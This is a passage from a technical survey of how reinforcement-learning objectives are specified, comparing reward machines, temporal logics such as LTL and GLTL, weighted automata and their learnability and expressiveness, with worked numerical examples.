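For δ = 0.1, that is 161 steps if p = 0.01 and 16,094 steps if p = 0.0001. The number grows without limit as p approaches 0. For every formula that isn't finitary, Yang and colleagues label two environments of this kind so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching the goal.

They also tested several published algorithms for LTL objectives. For each one, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy with probability 0.9 rose steeply as p fell.

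The problem also affects safety properties, where Alur and colleagues call it a lack of robustness. Suppose a robot on a ledge must never fall, and it can either stay put or jump to another ledge. If its ledge is stable and every jump fails, it should stay. But if the ledge collapses with probability one in a million at each step, and a jump succeeds with the same tiny probability, the robot is certain to fall if it stays forever, so the best policy is to jump at once. The two environments are almost indistinguishable, but the best policy for the second is certain to fail in the first. With discounted rewards, small errors in the estimated probabilities cause only small losses.

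In a later paper, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) give a general sufficient condition for PAC-learnability. For every ε there must be a horizon H such that any two runs that agree on their first H steps have values within ε of each other. If a computer can also calculate the values to any desired accuracy, it can run the learning algorithm. Discounted reward machines meet both conditions. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, a horizon of 917 steps is enough. A formula's value is either 0 or 1, so it meets the first condition only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether it holds. Discounting makes an objective learnable by reducing the weight of the distant future, which also prevents discounted rewards from expressing "eventually reach the dock".

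A designer who needs a guarantee can add a deadline to the task or supply information about the environment. In the example with two actions, for instance, the agent can work out how many tries it needs if it knows that p is at least 0.01.

Without such information, the agent can still learn in the limit. In round k, Le and colleagues' algorithm runs a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with γ = 1 − 1/k, accuracy 1/k and failure probability 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every policy the algorithm produces is optimal for the average reward. Together with their reward machine, this shows that an agent can learn every omega-regular objective in the limit. The impossibility result still applies, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for all environments, and the agent can't determine when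 its policies have become optimal.

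## Comparing formalisms by the policy rankings they can produce

An optimality-preserving translation only has to get the best policies right. Subramani and colleagues apply a stricter standard, the full policy ordering, to 17 formalisms, or ways of stating objectives. They compare every formalism with every other and with itself, for a total of 289 ordered pairs. One formalism matches another only if it can produce all of the other's rankings in every finite environment, so one ranking that it cannot produce in one environment is enough to show that it falls short. The standard is lenient in another respect, because the designer may write a new specification for each environment, knowing all its transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues' translations had to work without that knowledge.

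The table covers four of the 17 formalisms. Markov rewards and reward machines use discounted returns here, with any discount factor below 1. Limit averages use Markov rewards. The propositions in LTL formulas are the transitions, so poorly chosen labels can't cause a formula to fail.

| Can the row produce every ranking of the column? | Markov reward | Limit average | Reward machine | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
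| Markov reward | yes | no (never leave) | no (XOR) | no (never leave) |
| Limit average | no (merging paths) | yes | no (merging paths) | no (merging paths) |
| Reward machine | yes | no (never leave) | yes | no (never leave) |
| LTL | no (three-way ranking) | no (three-way ranking) | no (three-way ranking) | yes |

Apart from the diagonal, the only "yes" is that reward machines can produce every policy ranking that Markov rewards can, since a Markov reward is a reward machine with one state. Four small examples are enough to show that the other eleven answers are "no".

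### Never leave the room

An agent starts in a room. At each step it leaves with probability α, and once outside it stays outside. The formula "never outside" has value 1 at α = 0. For any α above 0, even one in a million, the agent eventually leaves with probability 1, so the value is 0. A limit average can produce the same jump with a reward of 1 for each step that starts in the room. The expected average over the first N steps is 1 at α = 0, and otherwise

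(1 − (1 − α)ᴺ) / (αN),

which goes to 0 as N grows. Both objectives rank α = 0 first and all other values of α equal.

With discounting, the same rewards give the value 1 / (1 − γ(1 − α)). For γ = 0.99, this is 100 at α = 0, 99.02 at α = 0.0001, 50.25 at α = 0.01 and 1 at α = 1. The right policy has the highest value, but the other policies are not tied.

No choice of discounted rewards can tie them and still keep α = 0 on top. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1. Until it leaves, an agent has the same history as one that never leaves, so both earn the same rewards. The probability that it has left by the end of step t, counting from 0, is 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ⁺¹, and from then on the two rewards differ by at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted differences shows that the two values differ by at most

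α / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))).

This bound approaches 0 as α approaches 0. So if all policies with α > 0 have the same value v, the policy with α = 0 must also have value v. The argument holds for any number of machine states, so adding memory doesn't help.

The example is a weaker objection to discounting than it looks. Full rankings matter when training stops short of an optimal policy, but the ranking that discounted rewards fail to produce here ranks an agent that leaves once in a million steps the same as one that leaves immediately. Under that ranking, reducing α during training would not improve an agent's rank until α reached zero, whereas the discounted ranking favours every reduction.

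### First, second and third place

The next environment has one state and three actions, a, b and c, which all lead back to it. The designer wants to rank "always a" above "always b", and "always b" above "always c". Each of these policies produces exactly one trace, and a formula is either true or false of that trace. Each policy therefore has a value of 1 or 0, so at least two of the three tie.

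Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the three actions solve the problem. The discounted values are 10, 0 and −10 with γ = 0.9, and the limit averages are 1, 0 and −1.

The argument applies to every language whose sentences are true or false of a trace, so moving from LTL to all omega-regular languages would not help. In a random environment, a formula's value can lie strictly between 0 and 1, so a single formula may rank many policies. But the environment's probabilities then determine the order, and the designer can't adjust them. Assigning different numbers to several formulas, as Brafman and colleagues do for finite traces, would remove the limit, but the comparison allows only one formula.

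### Two paths that merge

Suppose a robot can reach its charging station through an upper or a lower corridor. Either way it arrives after two steps and then stays there forever. The designer prefers the upper corridor.

A discounted Markov reward of 1 for entering the upper corridor gives that route a value of 1 and the other route a value of 0. The formula "eventually in the upper corridor" gives the same two values. But the limit average of either route is the reward for staying at the station. Even if entering the upper corridor earned 1,000, the two averages would differ by 0.001 after a million steps, and their limits would be equal.

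### XOR when one run visits both rooms

In Subramani and colleagues' version of XOR, the task of using different buttons in the two rooms, the robot moves to the other room after every press, so each run shows what it does in both. The occupancy measures of the four policies are the same as before, and a Markov reward still fails. A formula and a reward machine now succeed. If a and b stand for the two buttons, the formula

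(a → X b) ∧ (b → X a)

is true exactly when the first two presses differ. The reward machine remembers the last press and gives a reward of 1 whenever the next one is different. With γ = 0.9, the policies AB and BA earn 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and AA and BB earn 0.

The two objectives also rank policies that choose at random the same way. If the robot presses A with probability p in the left room and q in the right room, the formula's value is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and the machine's value is 9 times that. Under a Markov reward, the value is a constant plus a multiple of p plus a multiple of q, so it can't contain the product pq, which the XOR formula's value includes.

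Kazemi and colleagues combine reward machines with average rewards. This combination would pass all four tests, but the 17 formalisms compared here include only discounted machines. A machine with average rewards could remember which corridor the robot took and give 1 on every later step if it was the upper one. The Markov rewards above already work with averages for "never leave" and the three-way ranking, and the XOR machine has an average of 1 for AB and BA and 0 for AA and BB. Much of the weakness of limit averages in the table therefore comes from the Markov reward. However, four examples can't show that the combination would match discounted machines in every environment.

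### Assigning numbers to runs, occupancy measures and policies

Most of the other 13 formalisms are more abstract. Three of them let the designer assign numbers freely, but to different things:

- A function of trajectories gives each complete run a number, and a policy's value is the expected number.
- A function of occupancy measures gives each occupancy measure a number.
- A function of policies gives each policy a number directly.

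Functions of trajectories cover everything in the table, because a discounted return, a long-run average and a truth value are all numbers assigned to a run. But a policy's value is the average over its runs, so a policy that follows one of two runs at random can't rank below both. Regularised reinforcement learning, another of the 17 formalisms, can rank it below both, because it adds a term at each step that depends on the agent's action probabilities and can penalise random choices. A function of trajectories also can't express indifference between probabilities of success above a threshold.

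Functions of occupancy measures can express both, and they also include all functions of trajectories. For a stationary policy, the occupancy measure contains the same information as the full distribution over runs. Dividing the discounted expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s by the total for all actions in s gives the probability that the policy chooses a in s. The occupancy measure therefore determines the policy in every state it reaches, and with it the distribution over runs.

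Functions of policies can also separate two policies that differ only in states neither of them ever reaches. Few designers will need this.

Subramani and colleagues themselves question whether there is any reason to go beyond functions of trajectories. Suppose an environment has finitely many possible trajectories and a designer judges policies only by their distributions over trajectories. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, any ranking that no function of trajectories can produce then violates the continuity or independence axiom. A designer who accepts both axioms therefore gains nothing from the more expressive formalisms.

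### Rankings that no numbers can represent

A function of policies cannot produce every ranking, even though it may assign any number to any policy. For example, it cannot produce lexicographic rankings, which compare policies on a first criterion and use a second one only to break ties.

Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row. It takes the safe route with probability x, and then the fast vehicle with probability y. Policies with a higher x rank higher, and y matters only if x is equal. If a function J(x, y) represented this ranking, the following would hold:

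1. For each x, J(x, 1) is greater than J(x, 0), so there is a gap between them. Every gap on the number line contains a rational number, so pick one.
2. If x′ is greater than x, then J(x′, 0) is greater than J(x, 1). The gap for x′ lies entirely above the gap for x, so the two rational numbers are different.
3. Every x between 0 and 1 therefore has its own rational number. This is impossible, because the numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable and the rational numbers are countable.

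A score with a large weight on the first criterion still misranks some policies. The score 1000x + y gives 500.5 to the policy with x = 0.5005 and y = 0, and 501 to the policy with x = 0.5 and y = 1, although the first should rank higher. If the agent could choose x only in steps of 0.01, the same score would rank every policy correctly. The impossibility depends on probabilities that can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

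To include such rankings, the comparison also covers formalisms that state an order directly instead of assigning numbers. An order on occupancy measures can be lexicographic, but it can't separate policies that differ only in unreached states. Functions of policies can separate those policies but can't express lexicographic orders, so neither formalism includes the other. A policy ordering is more expressive than both and can express any ranking of policies, because the specification is the ranking itself.

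Lexicographic rankings are useful when an outcome is so unsafe that any probability of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative, a case that Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Such a preference violates continuity. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms always have a utility, but it may be a list of numbers compared lexicographically. Here the list needs only two numbers, the probability of staying safe followed by the expected reward. In the paper's four-step example, the agent gives up a high reward when the other direction is safer, and goes for the reward when both directions are equally risky.

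Shakerinava and colleagues also show that optimal policies for such objectives keep many convenient properties of the ordinary case, unlike those for constrained problems, where the agent maximises one reward subject to limits on others. They cite earlier learning algorithms for lexicographic objectives with convergence proofs. An objective can therefore be practical to optimise even if no real-valued function can express it.

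### What changes with history-dependent policies

The rankings include only stationary policies, so they exclude the coffee robot's direct delivery. Subramani and colleagues chose stationary policies because common learning algorithms produce them, and they also examine what changes without this restriction.

All the negative results remain. If two objectives agree on all policies, they also agree on the stationary ones, so a disagreement among stationary policies is enough to separate them. Some positive results fail, because an occupancy measure no longer determines the distribution over runs. For example, take one state with two buttons and compare two policies:

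- The agent tosses a fair coin once and presses the same button forever.
- The agent tosses a fair coin before every press.

With γ = 0.9, both policies have a discounted expected count of 5 for each button, so every order on occupancy measures ranks them equally. A reward machine that gives 1 whenever a press differs from the last one assigns 0 to the first policy and 4.5 to the second. For stationary policies, orders on occupancy measures are near the top of the comparison and reward machines are near the bottom, but here a reward machine distinguishes two policies that no such order can. Several pairs of formalisms are still undecided in Subramani and colleagues' table for history-dependent policies.

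### Equivalences that need unlimited resources

Some formalisms are equally expressive only because the definitions allow unrealistic specifications. One of the 17 formalisms applies an arbitrary function f to the discounted return of each trajectory before averaging. Subramani and colleagues prove that it can produce every policy ranking that a function of trajectories can. They choose rewards so that no two trajectories have the same return.

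For instance, suppose an environment has ten transitions, numbered 0 to 9, with these numbers as rewards and γ = 0.01. A run that begins with transitions 3, 1 and 4 has a return that begins 3.0104, so the digits of the return list the run's transitions in order. The function f can then decode the digits and assign the run any value. A standard floating-point number holds about 16 digits, which covers only about eight steps. The function f may also be discontinuous, so that a tiny rounding error changes the value completely.

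Objectives that combine the expected returns of several reward functions are also as expressive as functions of occupancy measures if each transition gets its own reward function, which gives 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. This takes up to 400 reward functions with 10 states and 4 actions, and up to 4 million with 1,000 states. Subramani and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with limited precision, continuous functions or a cap on the number of rewards. They expect some of the equivalences to fail to hold in practice.

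### Expressiveness and optimisation

The comparison also doesn't measure how hard it is to find a good policy. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms can be optimised efficiently in general, but they leave the question to future work. The policy ordering is an extreme case, since a designer who could write down the complete ranking of policies would already know which one is best.

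Abel and Ho point out that much of the historical interest in rewards has had little to do with what they can express. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which finds the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Reward machines keep this advantage when each state combines the environment's state with the machine's. With an arbitrary function of trajectories, the value of the next state may depend on the whole history, so dynamic programming has no fixed set of states to work with.

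## Temporal logics and automata with numerical values

An LTL formula is either true or false of a trace, so it can't rank "always a", "always b" and "always c" in that order. Rewards can express this ranking, but a reader can't tell from a reward of 0.7 on a transition what a robot has achieved. Some intermediate formalisms give formulas values between 0 and 1, and others put numerical weights on the transitions of an automaton.

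### Formulas with values between 0 and 1

*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) replaces truth values with numbers. A proposition has the value 1 where it is true and 0 where it is false. The value of ¬φ is 1 minus the value of φ. "Or" takes the larger of two values, "and" takes the smaller, and X φ has the value that φ has one step later. For φ U ψ, each number of steps k gives a candidate value, which is the smallest of ψ's value k steps from now and φ's values at the k steps before that. The value of φ U ψ is the highest candidate over all k. When every value is 0 or 1, this is ordinary LTL.

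Two kinds of operator produce values in between:

- A quality operator combines values at a single step. It can multiply a value by a constant between 0 and 1, or average the values of two formulas. For example, a ∨ ½b gives the three policies the values 1, ½ and 0.
- A discounting operator lowers a value according to the delay. It uses a function η that decreases strictly towards 0, such as η(k) = 0.9ᵏ. The discounting "until", written φ U_η ψ, works like φ U ψ but first multiplies every value k steps ahead by η(k).

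As before, F_η ψ abbreviates "true U_η ψ", and G_η φ abbreviates ¬F_η¬φ. If the robot first reaches the office after k steps, F_η o has the value η(k). If it first knocks over the decoration after k steps, G_η ¬d has the value 1 − η(k). Quality operators can't express this kind of discounting because they depend only on the values in one state, not on how long it took to get there, as *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) points out.

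*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) presents geometric LTL (GLTL), whose temporal operators have random deadlines. At each step, an operator that is still undecided expires with probability 1 − μ. "Eventually" fails if it expires before its goal is reached, and "always" succeeds if it expires before a violation. The value of a formula is the probability that it succeeds.

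To compare these, suppose the robot goes to the coffee room, the office and the alcove, returning to the hall in between, and from then on visits only the coffee room. Counting from 0, it is at the office at step 2 and knocks over the decoration at step 4. With η(k) = 0.9ᵏ and μ = 0.9, the formula F o ∧ G ¬d has these values:

| Reading | F o | G ¬d | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LTL | 1 | 0 | 0 |
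| Average in place of "and" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Discounting operators | 0.81 | 0.344 | 0.344 |
| GLTL | 0.81 | 0.344 | 0.279 |

The discounted logic and GLTL give the same values for single operators because 0.9ᵏ is also the probability that a GLTL operator lasts k steps. They give different values for "and" because the discounted logic takes the smaller of the two values, while GLTL multiplies the two probabilities, since its operators expire independently.

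The robot doesn't leave the decoration alone on this trace, so none of the three positive values is the probability that it does. GLTL's 0.279 is the probability of succeeding at a task with random deadlines, whose typical length the designer sets by choosing μ.

Random deadlines make values less sensitive to small probabilities. If an agent leaves a room with probability α at each step, GLTL gives "never outside" the value

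(1 − μ) / (1 − μ(1 − α)).

For μ = 0.9, this value is 1 at α = 0 and 0.9991 at α = 0.0001, whereas the value under ordinary LTL drops from 1 to 0. The formula is the discounted return from the same example, multiplied by 1 − μ.

Littman and colleagues turn a GLTL formula into a small MDP and combine it with the environment. In one grid world, the agent must reach a red cell without touching a blue one, and then reach a green cell. Its optimal path goes around a wall of blue cells to reach the red cell, then through the wall to reach the green one. The grid has 25 states, and the combined MDP has 98.

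Nested operators are harder to interpret. In this construction, "eventually" restarts the formula inside it only after the previous attempt has failed, so it can miss an attempt that would have started meanwhile, whereas LTL considers an attempt from every step. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, describe GLTL's semantics for nested operators as unclear.

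### Checking a discounted formula

Almagor and colleagues keep the ordinary operators alongside the discounting ones, so a designer can write G(r → F_η o), which requires a visit after every request and gives a higher value to faster visits. If the robot takes 1, 2 and 5 steps to answer three requests, the value is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The slowest response determines the value, however many fast ones there are, because the logic takes minima and maxima and never adds values.

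A formula can now have infinitely many values, but checking whether its value reaches a threshold doesn't require telling most of them apart. For example, F_η o has a value of at least 0.5 exactly when the robot reaches the office within six steps, since 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 and 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. A finite automaton can check whether the robot does so. With exponential discounting, deciding whether all runs of a system reach a given threshold is PSPACE-complete, as is model checking for ordinary LTL.

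Multiplying by constants adds neither difficulty nor expressive power to this logic. Even with a single discounting function, averaging makes some questions undecidable, including whether a formula meets a threshold on every trace.

### Policies and reward machines for discounted LTL

Alur and colleagues' 2023 paper studies a version of discounted LTL in which every temporal operator, including "next", discounts exponentially. The value of a policy is the expected value of the formula under that policy. Ordinary LTL always has an optimal policy with finite memory, but discounted LTL may not have one if its operators have different discount factors.

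In their example, the agent waits in a start state for a random number of steps, k₀. It then enters a state where p holds and chooses how many steps, k₁, to stay there before moving on to a state where q holds forever. The formula is F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p ∧ F_λ₂ q with λ₁ < λ₂, and its value is

min(λ₁^k₀ × (1 − λ₂^k₁), λ₂^(k₀ + k₁)).

Staying longer raises the first number and lowers the second, so the agent should stop roughly where the two are equal. With λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.9, the best k₁ is 7 after a wait of 1 step, 13 after a wait of 10 and 23 after a wait of 20. The agent therefore has to remember how long it waited, and the wait can be arbitrarily long. A discounted reward machine always has an optimal policy with finite memory, so no discounted reward machine can express this formula.

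If all operators share one discount factor λ, the problem disappears. Alur and colleagues compile any such formula into a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's value on every trace:

- For F o, the machine gives 0 until the robot reaches the office and 1 − λ on every step from then on. If the robot arrives at step k, these rewards add up to λᵏ.
- For negation, it replaces each reward c with (1 − λ) − c.
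- For "or", it runs the machines for both parts and stores how far one return is ahead of the other, divided by λⁿ after n steps. When this scaled lead reaches 1, the part that is behind can no longer catch up, and the machine drops it.

The scaled lead takes only finitely many values because the rewards are constant within each loop of the parts' machines.

Since the values agree on every trace, the machine ranks all policies exactly as the formula does. This doesn't avoid the impossibility results for ordinary LTL, because discounting changes the task. In the dock example, a slow enough lift still makes the unreliable route optimal.

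Discounting can even give a contradiction a positive value. No trace satisfies G p ∧ F ¬p, but with λ = 0.99 a trace on which p holds for exactly 69 steps gets a value of almost 0.5. An optimal policy has to count those 69 steps, or 693 steps when λ = 0.999.

Like discounted rewards, discounted LTL is PAC-learnable, whether or not the discount factors are equal. If the largest discount factor is 0.99, the first 459 steps determine a formula's value to within a tolerance of 0.01. However, the algorithm in the proof stores the history of labels up to this horizon. Even with a single proposition, there can be 2⁴⁵⁹ such histories, so the theorem shows that a bound on the number of samples exists but does not give a practical method.

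### Automata with weights

The other approach starts from automata. *Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010) defines a weighted automaton as a finite automaton in which every transition has a rational number as its weight. Each state has at least one transition for every label and may have several. A run produces a sequence of weights, which a value function turns into one number. The value of a trace is the highest value of any run on it. The paper calls the resulting function from traces to numbers a quantitative language.

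The value functions for infinite traces include:

- Disc: the discounted sum
- LimAvg: the long-run average
- LimSup: the largest weight that occurs infinitely often
- LimInf: the smallest weight that occurs infinitely often
- Sup: the largest weight that occurs at all

In one of the paper's examples, the weights are the energy used by a motor. Each step uses 0 if the motor stays off, 2 if it stays on and 10 if it switches on or off. The motor starts off. If it turns on and stays on, the weights are 10, 2, 2, 2, and so on. If it alternates between two steps on and two steps off, the weights repeat 10, 2, 10, 0 forever.

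| Motor | Disc, γ = 0.9 | LimAvg | LimSup | LimInf | Sup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on | 28 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Alternates | 57.9 | 5.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A reward machine that reads labels is a deterministic weighted automaton. Each state u has exactly one transition for each label ℓ, which leads to δᵤ(u, ℓ) and has weight δᵣ(u, ℓ). Every trace therefore has a single run, whose weights are the machine's rewards. Disc gives the discounted return, and LimAvg gives the limit average. With weights 0 and 1, LimSup automata are Büchi automata and LimInf automata are co-Büchi automata.

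Accepting every trace whose value reaches a cut-off is one way to turn a numerical value back into a yes-or-no task. *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010) shows that the set of accepted traces need not be omega-regular, even if the weighted automaton is deterministic. For instance, let a have weight 1 and b weight 0, and consider the traces with a long-run average of at least ½. Suppose a deterministic Rabin automaton with at most n states recognised this set. It would accept the trace that repeats n a's followed by n b's. While reading each block of b's, it must return to some state, so we can repeat the b's of that loop in every block. The automaton still visits the same states infinitely often, so it wrongly accepts the new trace, whose average is below ½.

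Tasks can be defined by cut-off sets or by omega-regular sets, and neither way includes the other. Some omega-regular sets are not the cut-off set of any LimAvg or Disc automaton. If no trace has a value close to the cut-off, the cut-off set is omega-regular for deterministic LimAvg automata and for all Disc automata.

### Which automata can be made deterministic

Nondeterminism makes specifications easier to write, but it causes the same problem as in Büchi automata, because an agent has to choose the automaton's transitions before it knows what the environment will do. Kazemi and colleagues allow nondeterministic reward machines and let the agent make the choices. Making the automaton deterministic would remove the choices, but this isn't always possible.

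| Value function | Equivalent deterministic automaton? | Does every trace reach a given value? |
|---|---|---|
| Sup, LimInf | always | decidable |
| LimSup | not always | decidable |
| LimAvg | not always, even approximately | undecidable |
| Disc | guaranteed only for γ = ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on; approximately, always | open |

*Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata* (Boker and Henzinger, 2014) proves the results for discounted sums. Its deterministic automaton stores each possible run's lag behind the best one, scaled up as in the construction for "or", and drops any run that is too far behind to recover. With γ = ½ and whole-number weights, each step changes the scaled lag by a whole number and then doubles it, so the lag is always a whole number and only finitely many values are small enough for a run to recover. With γ = 0.99, a lag of 1 grows to 1.0101…, and the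 values can come arbitrarily close together, so the deterministic versions of some automata would need infinitely many states. Rounding the lags gives an approximation with finitely many states, though their number can grow exponentially as γ approaches 1.

LimSup automata can be made deterministic if the new automaton may use a stronger condition, just as Büchi automata can be converted to deterministic Rabin or parity automata. Boker and Henzinger note that without a stronger condition, even approximate determinization is impossible.

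The last column of the table covers nondeterministic automata. Checking whether at least one trace reaches a given value is much easier, and takes polynomial time for all these value functions. For deterministic automata with discounted sums or limit averages, checking whether one automaton's value is at least as high as another's on every trace also takes polynomial time. Designers who write reward machines directly therefore avoid the undecidable cases.

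Discounted reward machines don't support every way of combining specifications. A single reward machine can always produce the sum of the returns of two machines with the same discount factor, but it can't always produce the larger of the two returns. The construction for "or" in discounted LTL, which takes the larger of two values, works because the machines built from its formulas have a special form.

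### Safety and liveness for numbers

Safety and liveness, which concern what a monitor can rule out after finitely many steps, can also be defined for properties that give each trace a numerical value. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) considers claims that a trace's value is at least v. A property is safe if a monitor can refute every false claim of this kind after finitely many steps, because no continuation can reach v. It is co-safe if the same holds for claims that the value is at most v. It is live if every trace with less than the highest possible value has some false "at least v" claim that the monitor can never refute.

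Response times provide examples of each:

- The shortest response time so far can only fall, so the shortest response time is safe.
- The longest response time so far can only rise, so the longest response time is co-safe.
- No finite history limits the long-run average response time, so a monitor can refute neither kind of claim about it.

A discounted return is both safe and co-safe, because for any desired accuracy there is a fixed number of steps that determines the return to that accuracy. It is the numerical counterpart of a yes-or-no property that a monitor can always decide within a fixed number of steps.

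Boker and colleagues prove that every numerical property is the minimum of a safe one and a live one. The value of the safe part is the limit, as the trace grows, of the highest value still possible. For example, a reward machine might give 1 on each step that the robot is at the office, but 0 forever once the robot has knocked over the decoration. The value of a trace is the limit average of these rewards. If any sequence of labels is possible, the safe part is 1 on traces without an accident and 0 on the others. The live part is the long-run fraction of steps the robot is at the office, whether or not there is an accident, and the machine's value is the smaller of the two.

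Their methods also determine whether an automaton is safe or live. They do so even for nondeterministic LimAvg automata, although no algorithm can decide whether two such automata assign the same values.

### A formula first, then rewards

A designer can keep a formula and a reward separate, rather than merging them into one number, and give the formula priority. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) adds a reward to each transition of a Büchi automaton. The agent must first maximise the probability of making accepting transitions infinitely often, then maximise the discounted return among the policies that do this.

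The main example is a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office, A, B, C and D. An electrical wire hangs across the direct path from A to B. The robot can reach B through D and C and then return the same way, or it can try to fix the wire, but the attempt disables the robot with probability 1/5. After a successful repair, it can use the direct path in every round.

Suppose each side of the square takes 5 steps. A safe round then takes 30 steps, and a round after the repair takes 20. If a reward machine gives 1 for each completed round and γ = 0.99, the safe policy is worth 2.84 and the risky one is worth 0.8 × 4.49 = 3.59, so the robot tries to fix the wire. Raising γ doesn't help, because the risky policy is always worth at least 1.2 times as much as the safe one. An omega-regular reward machine that marks completed rounds as accepting makes the robot take the safe route, which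 keeps the patrol going with probability 1.

Hahn and colleagues conclude that reward machines fail to capture intuitive specifications. In this example, the failure comes from adding up discounted rewards for rounds, since Le and colleagues' reward machine with limit averages would also lead to the safe route. The hybrid's advantage is that it can express preferences the formula doesn't specify. For example, a robot that must deliver both mail and coffee can get a higher reward for collecting the mail first, so that the coffee stays hot.

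Giving the formula absolute priority can leave the agent without an optimal policy. Suppose that at every step the agent can choose a, which earns 1, or b, which earns 0, and that the formula requires infinitely many b's. With γ = 0.9, choosing a 50 times and b from then on earns 9.95. Switching later always earns more, but never switching violates the formula, so no policy that satisfies the formula reaches the limit of 10.

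For learning, Hahn and colleagues split the task into two phases. In the first phase, the agent collects the ordinary rewards, and the phase ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, which has the same effect as discounting. The second phase uses the earlier construction with ζ and an extra final state, but reaching this state earns a large reward f. Like ζ, f must be large enough for the environment, so the designer has to guess it too.

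They tested the method on nine tasks with between 6 and 1,254 states in the product. The values of the learned policies matched the values calculated from the known transition probabilities. The patrol with the wire took 350,000 training episodes and 165 seconds.

### Rewards for partial success

Formulas with values can also help an agent that rarely or never completes a task by chance. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use LTLf with values between 0 and 1, and their propositions have degrees too. In Cart Pole, for instance, the degree to which the pole is balanced is

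(0.209 − |angle|) / 0.209

for angles of up to 0.209 radians and 0 beyond that. At 0.05 radians it is 0.76, whereas a yes-or-no label would simply be true.

A quantitative reward monitor computes the formula's value during the run. It has a finite set of states and registers for numbers such as the lowest degree of balance so far. At each step it gives a reward proportional to the current value. The number of states and transitions grows linearly with the size of the formula, but the registers hold real numbers, so the monitor is not a finite-state machine. Adalat and Belardinelli's product pairs the environment's state with the monitor's state but omits the registers. Two histories with different stored minima can therefore lead to the same pair and receive different rewards, so the rewards aren't always Markovian on these pairs.

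They compared the monitors with yes-or-no monitors and with handcrafted rewards in 12 environments. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measured how much of the task it completed, averaged over training. The table shows six of the results as percentages.

| Environment | Handcrafted reward | Yes-or-no monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.07 | 4.84 | 94.77 |
| Pendulum | 74.39 | 45.03 | 72.11 |
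| Taxi | 71.19 | 46.50 | 52.76 |
| Conveyor Belt | 60.96 | 27.10 | 28.70 |
| Mountain Car | 39.82 | 37.04 | 42.28 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.86 | 62.16 | 58.96 |

The quantitative monitor beat the yes-or-no monitor in all of the 12 environments except Frozen Lake, though sometimes by very little. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that in small grid worlds the distance to the goal is a poor guide because it ignores obstacles. The handcrafted reward did best in nine environments. In Cart Pole, the hidden score is the average of the same two degrees that the quantitative monitor uses, so the comparison partly favours that monitor.

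The expected values of policies, and even their ranking, depend on how the designer defines the degrees. Suppose one policy lets the pole tilt to half the permitted angle in every run but never drops it, while a second keeps it upright in half of all runs and drops it in the rest. "Always balanced" takes the lowest degree in each run, so both policies have an expected value of 0.5, although the first keeps the pole up with probability 1 and the second with probability ½. Squaring the degree of balance or taking its square root doesn't change which of two angles is better, but it does change the ranking of the policies. The first policy's expected value falls to 0.25 with the square and rises to 0.71 with the square root, while the second policy's stays at 0.5 in both cases.

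## Tasks that need more memory than a finite automaton

A quantitative monitor uses its registers to grade a run, but some tasks need unlimited memory just to determine whether the run has succeeded. Suppose a courier robot must deliver exactly as many parcels as it collects. Let g be true on each step when the robot collects a parcel and h on each step when it delivers one, and suppose g and h are never true on the same step. A finite trace satisfies the task if g and h are true equally often.

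### Why finite memory is not enough

No finite automaton accepts exactly these traces. Suppose an automaton with n states did.

1. Run it on n + 1 traces, made up of 1, 2, 3, … and n + 1 collections.
2. There are only n states, so two of these traces end in the same state. Call their numbers of collections i and j, with i smaller than j.
3. Continue both traces with i deliveries. The automaton reads the same labels from the same state, so it again ends in the same state on both.
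4. It therefore accepts both traces or rejects both. But the first satisfies the task, and the second leaves j − i parcels undelivered.

A reward machine fails for the same reason, since it would give both traces the same reward on the last step.

If the robot can carry at most k parcels, k + 1 states are enough, one for each load from 0 to k. Fewer are not enough, because the automaton must be in a different state after 0, 1, … and k collections. (If the labels could record a load above the limit, the automaton would need one more state for failure.) With a limit of three parcels, four states are enough even if the robot delivers a million parcels in total, because the automaton stores only the current load.

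LTLf can express this limited task too, because its language is star-free. If a block of labels changes the load, repeating the block eventually breaks a limit, so repeating a block never makes the automaton cycle through two or more states.

A time limit also makes the task regular, because it caps how many parcels the robot can collect. Real robots have carrying limits and training episodes end, so in practice a stronger machine is useful mainly because one small description replaces a series of ever larger automata.

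### Adding a stack

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* adds a stack to reward machines. The stack is a list of symbols that the machine can read and change only at the top. The current state, the label and the top symbol determine the next state, the reward and the symbols that replace the top one. The machine can also make silent moves, which don't read a label.

For the parcel task, the machine adds a token to the stack when the robot collects a parcel and removes one when the robot delivers a parcel. A special symbol marks the bottom of the stack. When this symbol is on top, the robot has delivered every parcel it has collected.

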